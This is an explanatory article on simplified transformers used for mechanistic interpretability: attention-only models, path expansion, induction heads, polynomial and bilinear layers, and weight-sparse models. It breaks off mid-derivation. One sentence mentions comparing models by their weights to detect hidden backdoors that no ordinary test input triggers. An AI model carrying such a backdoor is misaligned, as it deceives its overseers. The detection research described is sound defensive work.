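# Simplified language models as testbeds: attention-only, polynomial and sparse transformers, and what they show about how predictions are formed

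## What makes a standard language model hard to take apart, and what have researchers simplified?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. People choose a transformer's layout and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody specifies what a given weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

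Standard transformers are hard to take apart, so some researchers train simplified ones and study those instead. They leave out whole layers, replace operations that are hard to analyze with multiplication, or make nearly all the weights zero. How much these changes help depends on what makes an ordinary model difficult to understand.

### One prediction, from text to probabilities

Suppose the text so far is "Keep that in". A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues). The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If each of the three words is one token, replacing each token with its column turns the text into three vectors, one per position. Many models also add a vector that encodes the position.

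From here on, each position keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result, so the vector at the end is the embedding plus everything that the layers have added along the way:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

As the formula suggests, there are two kinds of layer, and they alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "in", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position so far. This gives one score each for "Keep", "that" and "in". A function called softmax turns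 the scores $s_j$ into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". If most of the weight falls on "Keep", the stream at "in" then carries the information that "keep" came earlier, and the prediction can shift towards "mind". Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this in small models. They also noticed that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which they call the QK circuit, determines which positions a head attends to, and $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them.

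The other kind of layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position on its own:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. Each entry is a neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on every neuron separately, and $W_2$ maps the list back to the width of the stream. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. About two thirds of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

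Most transformers also apply layer normalisation before each layer. This subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides the result by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Engineers include it to keep the numbers at a manageable size during training.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at "in" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.5 and the text does continue with "mind", the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

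### Four obstacles to reading the weights

Most of these steps are matrix multiplications, which are easy to analyze in principle because two in a row can be combined into one. A researcher can multiply the matrix that one layer uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix that a later layer uses to read from it, and the product gives the earlier layer's direct effect on the later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such a product virtual weights. For instance, multiplying the unembedding by the embedding gives a table of how much each current token directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, regardless of the rest of the text. If the whole transformer worked this way, a researcher could determine what it does from its weights without running it.

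The activation function is where this breaks down most badly. Take a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the current token is "in", and let $x_2$ be 1 when "keep" occurred earlier. The neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The weight on $x_1$ is 1, but that alone does not determine how much "in" raises the neuron's output, because the effect also depends on $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 does nothing, since the neuron goes from ReLU(−1) to ReLU(0) and both are zero. If $x_2$ is 1, the same switch raises the output from 0 to 1.

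Inputs can interact without making the computation hard to analyze. The product $x_1 x_2$ gives the same output as the ReLU neuron in all four cases, and the effect of $x_1$ still depends on $x_2$. But the product has a formula for this dependence, since changing $x_1$ by any amount changes the output by $x_2$ times that amount, for any values. With ReLU, one has to work out whether the total is above or below the threshold, and in a real MLP that total runs over hundreds or thousands of inputs.

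Sharkey describes a ReLU layer as multiplying the vector $Wx$, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on. In general, the only way to find the mask is to compute the layer's output and compare it with its input, which is circular if the goal is to explain the output. Twenty neurons can have up to about a million on/off patterns. This argument rules out a general algebraic shortcut, but individual trained neurons can still be easy to read, as the one above was.

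Softmax in attention causes a similar entanglement, but between tokens. Suppose a head gives "Keep" a score of 2 and one other token a score of 0. Softmax then puts 88% of the weight on "Keep". Adding a third token that also scores 2 drops the share of "Keep" to 47%, although nothing about "Keep" or "in" has changed. The QK circuit gives the score for any pair of tokens, but how much a head copies from a token depends on every other token it can attend to. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model once, recording the attention weights, and treating them as fixed. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, but this description holds only for texts that produce the same attention weights.

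Normalisation is milder. Subtracting the average and applying the learned scale and shift are steps that a researcher can fold into the neighbouring weights. What remains is the division, one number per position at each layer, but that number depends on the whole vector. If some layer triples the spread of the entries, everything the other layers contributed counts for a third as much from then on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, leave normalisation out of their formulas on the ground that for a fixed input it only rescales the contributions. That is fair for one text at a time. For someone who wants statements about all texts it is a real hindrance, and Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, complains that it makes the residual stream harder to interpret and the model harder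 to divide into circuits, the sub-networks responsible for particular behaviours. (The last softmax, from logits to probabilities, also mixes everything together. Many analyses simply stop at the logits.)

The remaining obstacle, superposition, would exist even if every operation were linear. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to some concept, such as "this text is French" or "a quotation is open". In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart. Measuring how strongly one feature is present then also picks up −0.5 for each of the others that is present. A ReLU turns that −0.5 into zero, so the overlap causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together. The individual coordinates are hard to interpret, because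 each one takes part in several features. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic.

The residual stream's limited size creates strong pressure towards such packing. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it, all communicating through the same vector. However, Barez and colleagues maintain that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are well documented, but they don't prove superposition, because they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

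Superposition also affects weights. If features overlap in the residual stream, the virtual weights between them overlap too, and some will be large even though they don't help the model predict. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines an interference weight as a virtual weight between interpretable units that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. In a small trained transformer, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so someone who read the weights in order of size would start with a connection that makes the model worse.

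### What researchers have changed

The most direct simplification is to remove part of the model. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues have no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 of each. They keep the residual stream and the attention heads, including the softmax, which is enough for path expansion, a method that writes the logits as a sum over routes through the model. Elhage and colleagues say they left out the MLPs partly because they had made little progress with them. They also leave normalisation out of their equations.

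Heimersheim went further and removed the normalisation layers from an already trained model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019). He removed them one at a time while continuing to train the model on 500 million tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends this to all four sizes of GPT-2. The resulting models are slightly less accurate and still have their MLPs, activation functions and softmax.

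Other researchers replace a part. A bilinear layer takes the place of an MLP and has no activation function. It multiplies its input by two different matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry, much like the product $x_1x_2$ above. Bilinear attention multiplies two sets of raw scores together, whereas a standard head puts one set through softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) combines both in transformers that contain only sums and products, so the output is a polynomial in the input. Papers also call such models multilinear models or tensor networks, after the tensors (arrays with any number of indices) that hold their weights. These models keep the residual stream, the alternating layers and the usual way of training. As far as anyone knows, they also leave room for superposition, since a bilinear layer can hold overlapping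 features too.

Logan Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million weights with these replacements but kept two kinds of normalisation. He says a tensor network can accommodate one of them, but concedes that it cannot accommodate the other, which is applied to queries and keys. A small part of each model is therefore not a polynomial.

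A constraint, by contrast, restricts the weights and leaves every operation in place, including activation functions and softmax. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers at OpenAI. After every training step they kept the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, so that in the most extreme case only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The constraint is meant to reduce superposition, because a neuron with few connections has little opportunity to take part in many things at once. Barez and colleagues describe related approaches that limit how many neurons are active or how many tokens a head attends to.

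Finally, researchers can make the model small. The transformer with the "utions" weight has a single layer, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and 2.9 million weights in all. It keeps its MLP and its attention softmax, so most of the obstacles remain, but the model is small enough for researchers to survey them exhaustively. Its builders left out normalisation, so the link between any two units is a fixed product of matrices. Researchers often combine small size with other simplifications. The attention-only models are also small, and the weight-sparse ones are small by the standards of their year.

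### Testbeds and replacements

People build these models for two reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

Most of this work uses simplified models as testbeds for methods and hypotheses about standard ones. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest possible transformers and worked upwards, hoping to find patterns that recur in larger models. Gao and colleagues propose a series of "interpretable model organisms", analogous to the fruit flies and mice used in biology, with capability up to that of GPT-3. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses sparse models to develop methods for explaining single weights until someone finds a suitable way to divide up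 the weights of an ordinary model.

A simplified model is useful as a testbed only to the extent that findings from it carry over to standard models. Gao and colleagues say it "seems plausible" that sparse and dense models share recurring circuit patterns. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this idea, in which different models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version. If only the weak version holds, researchers could use a testbed to learn which algorithms to look for in a standard model, but not where in the model to find them.

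Riggs argues instead for putting the simplified model to use. He thinks unreliable AI is acceptable where failure does little harm, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but not in a self-driving car. In *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026), his fullest statement of the case, he proposes that general-purpose black boxes keep doing low-stakes work while narrow interpretable models serve banks, power grids and medicine. Inefficiency is tolerable in the narrow models because they are small (he puts medical imaging networks at 10 to 150 million weights). He reckons that a model ten times less efficient but completely interpretable, meaning that engineers could cleanly debug it and make strong claims about its robustness, would support a multi-billion-dollar industry and give regulators something to require. His precedent is mammography in the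 United States, where a voluntary accreditation scheme of 1987 became a legal requirement in 1992.

Other researchers make parts of this argument but don't go as far. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) presents bilinear layers as an "interpretable drop-in replacement" for ordinary MLPs. Sharkey stresses that these layers perform close to the state of the art, so researchers might one day be able to analyse quite capable models formally. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept a modified architecture so that they can compare models by their weights alone, which matters for detecting hidden backdoors that no ordinary test input would trigger.

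The main worry about testbeds is whether their findings hold in standard transformers, but this doesn't matter for a replacement. A replacement does need to perform its task well enough, and somebody has to be able to interpret it. The size of the market is Riggs's guess, and the mammography scheme could become law because radiologists already knew how to judge an image. Interpretability has no comparable standard yet, as Riggs more or less acknowledges. He gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving the full problem and thinks the bottleneck is conceptual, because researchers do not yet know how to define simplicity, a feature or a circuit, even in a model whose every operation can be analyzed algebraically.

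## How does a model with attention and no MLPs form its predictions?

Work on transformers simple enough for their predictions to be written out in full largely began with the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2021. Most of these models have 12 heads per layer. Each head has 64 dimensions, the residual stream has 768, and a text can run to 2,048 tokens. Without MLPs, the only steps other than multiplication and addition are normalisation and the softmax inside attention. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, path expansion can split the logits into one term for each route from an input token to the output.

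### No layers: a table of word pairs

A model with no layers at all embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Let $t_i$ be a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $W_E t_i$ picks out that token's column of the embedding matrix. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

Here the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$, a table of the current token's direct effects on next-token scores. Nothing from earlier positions can reach the prediction, so the best the model can do is approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows the current one. These frequencies are called bigram statistics. The model can't match them exactly because the table has 50,000 by 50,000 entries, and the model has to compute them from vectors of 768 numbers.

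Every larger transformer contains the same product, and there it goes by the name of the direct path. It no longer matches the bigram frequencies, since other parts of the model predict some of them too. Elhage and colleagues found that it often covers pairs that no general rule of grammar would supply, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". (Despite its name, the unembedding doesn't undo the embedding. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.)

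### One layer: skip-trigrams

Now add one attention layer. Head $h$ looks at each position $j$ up to the current one, takes the embedding there, multiplies it by $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$ with attention weight $A^h_{ij}$. The unembedding then acts on the whole sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j\Big)$$

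Multiplying out the bracket gives the path expansion:

$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \underbrace{(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)}_{\text{OV table}}\, t_j$$

The attention weights come from a similar product. With $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^\top\, \underbrace{(W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E)}_{\text{QK table}}\, t_j$$

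and softmax over $j$ turns these scores into $A^h_{ij}$. (The formulas leave out position. The models add a vector for it just before computing queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream.)

Each head amounts to two tables over the vocabulary. The QK table lists the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV table lists how much each earlier token would change each next-token logit if the head attended only to it. Together they describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the probability of C. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams.

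In an example with invented numbers, a model with one head is given the text "Keep that in", and only three continuations are possible. With "in" as the query token, the QK table gives "Keep" a score of 2 and gives "that" and "in" scores of 0. Softmax then puts $e^2/(e^2+1+1)$, or 79%, of the attention on "Keep". The OV entries of "that" and "in" are all zero.

| | "mind" | "bay" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
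| Direct path from "in" | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| OV entries for "Keep" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Head's contribution (79% of the row above) | 3.15 | 3.15 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.15 | 2.15 | 3 |
| Probability | 69% | 9% | 22% |

The direct path alone would give "the" a probability of 87% and "mind" 12%. The head makes "mind" the most likely continuation.

It also makes "bay" nearly six times as likely as before, although nobody writes "keep that in bay". The OV entry for "bay" is there because the same head has to help with "keep at bay", and the OV table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues use this pair of phrases to explain an error that a single head can't avoid. A head's effect has the factored form

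$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the candidate. To raise "mind" after "keep … in", the head needs positive values of both $f_1(\text{keep}, \text{in})$ and $f_2(\text{keep}, \text{mind})$. To raise "bay" after "keep … at", it needs positive values of $f_1(\text{keep}, \text{at})$ and $f_2(\text{keep}, \text{bay})$. But then the products for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" are positive as well.

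The rest of the model can reduce these errors. In the example, the direct path keeps "mind" two points ahead of "bay" after "in", and a model with enough heads could use one for "in" and another for "at". Still, Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in trained models. They suspect that the trade-off helps the model overall, but they didn't measure how much the errors add to the loss or check whether larger models make the same mistakes.

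*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves a related limit for a whole attention layer. Given a list of $N$ numbers, the layer has to decide for each number whether it and two other entries add up to a multiple of some fixed modulus. One layer can't do this for long lists unless the number of heads, the width or the numerical precision grows as a power of $N$. A single head is enough when the layer has to find only one other entry. The three-number task is hard because attention scores compare tokens two at a time, which also causes the skip-trigram error, though the theorem itself doesn't cover text prediction.

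### What training puts in the tables

A model with attention and no MLPs forms its predictions mostly by copying. Elhage and colleagues examined the largest table entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models use a very large part of their capacity to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. The QK tables limit this copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. In one head, people's names score highest when the current token is " by", and place names when it is " from", so the model can repeat "Anne" after "by" and "Canada" after "from".

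Some entries reflect how the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the name splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other entries take some general knowledge to understand. For example, "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. A few heads mainly attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token.

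Finding copying by eye doesn't scale, so Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a head's OV table to detect it. If $M$ is the table, an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. When $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens in $v$ raises the logits of that same mixture, which could be a set of plural words that all make one another more likely. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, many of them complex numbers. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the tables. The test takes little compute, because a head's OV table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which can be computed from a 64 by 64 matrix.

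A positive result doesn't prove copying, though, and the researchers are open about this. Eigenvectors needn't be at right angles to each other, and that allows strange cases. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column shows what happens when the head attends to one of the tokens. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head passes perfectly. Yet it promotes the first token and suppresses the second whichever one it attends to, and nobody would call that copying. All that positive eigenvalues guarantee is copying "on average": they add up to the sum of the diagonal, so tokens raise their own logits on average, but individual tokens may not. Elhage and colleagues also tried looking at the diagonal directly and counting how often a token raises itself more than any other. These measures pointed the same way, but the researchers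 weren't confident that any of them captures copying in general. In slightly larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of tokens.

Individual table entries can be misleading. A head may have a zero where you would expect a large number, only because another head already has that effect. QK scores can't be compared between different current tokens, because adding a constant to all the scores of one query doesn't change the softmax output. A large entry can also be useless, like the weight from "IN" to "utions" in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

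The tables are also very large. A model with 12 heads has 25 of them, a QK and an OV table for each head plus one for the direct path, and each has 2.5 billion entries. That makes 62.5 billion numbers to describe a network with roughly 80 million weights. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model as one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. There is no algorithm left to discover, but nobody could keep all the contents in mind. They hoped that a suitable decomposition would compress the QK and OV tables, which was reasonable because each has a rank of at most 64.

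### Two layers: heads that use other heads

For two layers it helps to write a head as $A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, where the left factor moves information between positions and the right factor acts on the vector at each position. "Id" means leaving the positions, or the whole stream, as they are. Each layer then multiplies the stream by one bracket:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

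With 12 heads in a layer, each bracket has 13 parts, so the product has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One is the direct path. Another 24 go through a single head in either layer, and they look just like the head terms of a one-layer model. The other 144 pass through a head in each layer:

$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

Such a pair of heads behaves like one more attention head, with its own attention pattern and OV table, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if two heads each attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. The number of terms grows quickly with depth, and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion.

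The first layer affects the second layer's attention scores as well as the logits, because second-layer heads compute their scores from a stream that the first layer has already changed. A head's query at one position and its key at another each consist of 13 parts: the token's own embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. The score for each of the 12 second-layer heads is therefore another sum of 169 (13 × 13) terms.

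In K-composition, a first-layer head changes a later head's keys. Q-composition changes the later head's queries, and V-composition, which produces the virtual heads, changes the content it copies. A one-layer model cannot compose heads, and Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used composition mainly to build induction heads.

### An induction head, step by step

Suppose one of these models reads the special token that opens every text, followed by the arbitrary words "fig oar tin fig". Ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next word, but an induction head, working with a second head, predicts "oar" because "oar" followed "fig" earlier in the text.

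The first is a previous-token head in layer one. At every position, it attends to the previous token and adds a copy of that token's information to the stream. The stream at "oar" now carries "this token is oar" and "the token before was fig" in different directions.

In layer two, the induction head at the final "fig" forms a query from the current token. Its keys, however, come from what the previous-token head wrote. Of the 169 terms in the attention score, the one that matters is

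$$t_i^\top\, W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

which compares the current token with the token one place before position $j$. If the matrix in the middle has large positive entries where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to positions whose predecessor matches the current token. With an invented score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, the final "fig" sees the following.

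| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of text | start of text | 0 |
| 2 | fig | start of text | 0 |
| 3 | oar | fig | 5 |
| 4 | tin | oar | 0 |
| 5 | fig | tin | 0 |

Softmax puts 97% of the attention on position 3. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 3 itself, "oar", by raising its logit. If full attention to a token raises its logit by 6, 97% attention raises the logit for "oar" by about 5.8.

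A head in a one-layer model can't do what an induction head does, because its keys contain only the token at each position and nothing about the token before it. It can repeat "oar" after "fig" if "oar" tends to follow "fig" in the training data. An induction head doesn't depend on such statistics. If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the start token and contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

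If this account is right, induction heads should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. The matching matrix in the score and the OV table should also both have positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads were near the positive extreme for both. This second result risks being circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but they point out that a large product of matrices could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. I think the eigenvalue test's known weakness is a more serious concern, but the random-token experiment doesn't depend on that test.

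The circuit in that model turned out to be less tidy than it first appeared. To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices of each pair of heads and measured how large the product was, relative to the sizes of the two matrices. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}$$

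minus the value one would expect from random matrices of the same shape. The published diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other composition worth mentioning. A later correction traced this to a software bug. The code had rearranged the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the size of the product. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head in its central role, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

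Predicting "oar" after "fig" is safer if the words before "fig" also match those before its earlier occurrence. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. In one construction, a first-layer head weights those tokens by powers of three, so its output encodes their order. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

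Attention heads gradually differentiate and take on distinct jobs during training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in a two-layer attention-only transformer, using a measure of each head's complexity to follow the heads through training.

### Which terms matter for the loss

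A sum of 169 terms is easier to understand if most of them are negligible. Nobody can simply switch off a virtual head, since it exists only in the expanded equation, but Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all terms of a given order by running the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss is now that of the direct path alone.
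3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2. Those heads saw only token embeddings, so the logits contain the direct path and the single-head terms. Save the new outputs.
4. Add the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model this brings in the virtual heads and restores the full prediction.

Each order's contribution is the drop in loss from one run to the next. In the two-layer model, the single-head terms accounted for most of the heads' contribution, and the 144 virtual heads together had only a small effect. When the researchers split the single-head terms by layer, the second layer seemed more worth studying.

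The first layer is still needed. The procedure imposes the saved attention patterns throughout, and the induction heads' patterns depend on the previous-token head, so that head's help in deciding where to attend is counted as part of the second layer's effect. Elhage and colleagues stress that their result rules out an important role only for V-composition, and they suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

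Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum over paths in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They isolated individual paths in trained attention networks and found that longer paths performed worse at tasks such as memorising and sorting sequences, whatever the size of the model. They concluded that a transformer acts like a collection of shallow networks. This is consistent with the weak effects of virtual heads. However, the tasks were artificial, and a path that performs badly alone could still contribute when combined with others.

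### What is exact

In a model without normalisation, the terms of the expansion add up to exactly the logits that the network computes. The trained models do normalise the stream whenever a layer reads from it, and the division rescales every path through that point. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers.

Softmax imposes a more serious restriction, since the logits are linear in the tokens only while the attention pattern stays fixed. Suppose we replace "that" with "it" in "Keep that in", where "in" gives "it" a score of 2, the same as "Keep", and the OV entries for "it" are all zero. The linear description with the old attention pattern is exact for the original text, and it implies that the replacement changes nothing, so "mind" keeps its logit of 4.15. In the actual model, "it" draws attention away from "Keep", whose share falls from 79% to 47%. The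 logit for "mind" drops to 2.87, and "the" becomes the most likely continuation.

With the softmax included, a one-layer model's tables still determine its predictions exactly, but tokens compete for attention, so their contributions are no longer separate. Trained heads seem to rely heavily on this competition. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, small attention-only models usually attended to the single most "interesting" token instead of spreading their attention. With two heads, the models learned to rank tokens in opposite orders, so one head attended to tokens the other ignored. A token's effect then depends on the rest of the text and on which head attends to it, which neither head's OV table shows.

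In a two-layer model, the second layer's attention scores depend on the first layer's attention patterns, so one softmax is nested inside another. Holding the patterns fixed avoids this but doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Anthropic researchers describe the same gap in their work on full-size models in a 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their graphs of how features influence one another leave out how attention is computed. Another post there leaves open whether heads are the right units of analysis, since several heads in a layer may share features in superposition, and where a head attends may not be separable from what it copies.

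## How does a model made of polynomials form its predictions?

The softmax in attention and the activation functions in MLPs keep the path expansion from covering a whole transformer on every text. A polynomial model has neither, and computes every logit by multiplying and adding input numbers. Each logit is therefore a sum of terms such as $3x_1x_2$, and the same formula applies to every text because the coefficients (here the 3) depend only on the weights.

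### The bilinear layer

In a formula, the bilinear layer that takes the place of an MLP is

$$y = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

The input $x$ has $d$ entries, $L$ and $R$ have one row for each of $r$ hidden units, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit computes one number from $x$ with its row of $L$ and another with its row of $R$, and outputs their product. $D$ then maps the $r$ products back to the width of the residual stream. Many current language models use a similar layer, SwiGLU, which has the same three matrices but passes one of the two numbers through a smooth activation function before multiplying.

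Writing out the sums gives

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_{h=1}^{r} D_{kh}\,L_{hi}\,R_{hj}$$

so the whole layer is a tensor with three indices, where $B_{kij}$ is the weight of the product $x_ix_j$ in output $k$. For a single output, these weights form a square table called an interaction matrix. Sharkey proposed in 2023 that researchers use this form to interpret MLPs.

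With a width of 256 and 1,024 hidden units, $B$ has 16.8 million entries, but they can all be computed from fewer than 800,000 weights, so $B$ need not be stored. The formula for $B$ is a CP decomposition, a sum in which each term is a product of three vectors, with one term per hidden unit. The same tensor may have a shorter decomposition into quite different terms, so the hidden units may not be the layer's natural parts. Computing the smallest possible number of terms is NP-hard, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues note in their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026).

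Suppose the input is a sum of three features, $x = a_1f_1 + a_2f_2 + a_3f_3$. Let $B(f,g)$ be the vector whose $k$-th entry is $\sum_{ij}B_{kij}f_ig_j$. Then

$$y = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, B(f_i, f_j)$$

There are nine terms, or six after merging those that pair the same two features in opposite order. Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise nonlinear". The features interact, but one can study each pair separately and add up the results, which a ReLU layer doesn't allow. The vector $Lx$, which multiplies $Rx$, corresponds to the mask of ones and zeros that makes explanations of ReLU layers circular. But $Lx$ is a linear function of the input, so one can see from the weights how each feature changes it.

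### Splitting one output into squares

The simplest interesting case is $y = x_1x_2$, with a single hidden unit, $L = (1\;\,0)$, $R = (0\;\,1)$ and $D = 1$. As before, $x_1$ could be 1 when the current token is "in", and $x_2$ could be 1 when "keep" occurred earlier. The interaction matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Swapping $L$ and $R$ moves the 1 to the bottom left corner, but the layer still computes the same function, since $x_1x_2 = x_2x_1$. Only the sum of an entry and its mirror image affects the output, so we can average the matrix with its transpose:

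$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This works for any interaction matrix $M$. Every $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S = \frac12(M+M^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $A = \frac12(M-M^\top)$. Since $x^\top A x$ is a number, it equals its own transpose, $x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x$. It must therefore be zero, so $A$ contributes nothing for any input $x$.

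Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues and eigenvectors at right angles to each other. In the example, multiplying the matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(\frac12,\frac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $+\frac12$. Multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(-\frac12,\frac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $-\frac12$. Scaling both eigenvectors to length one, we get

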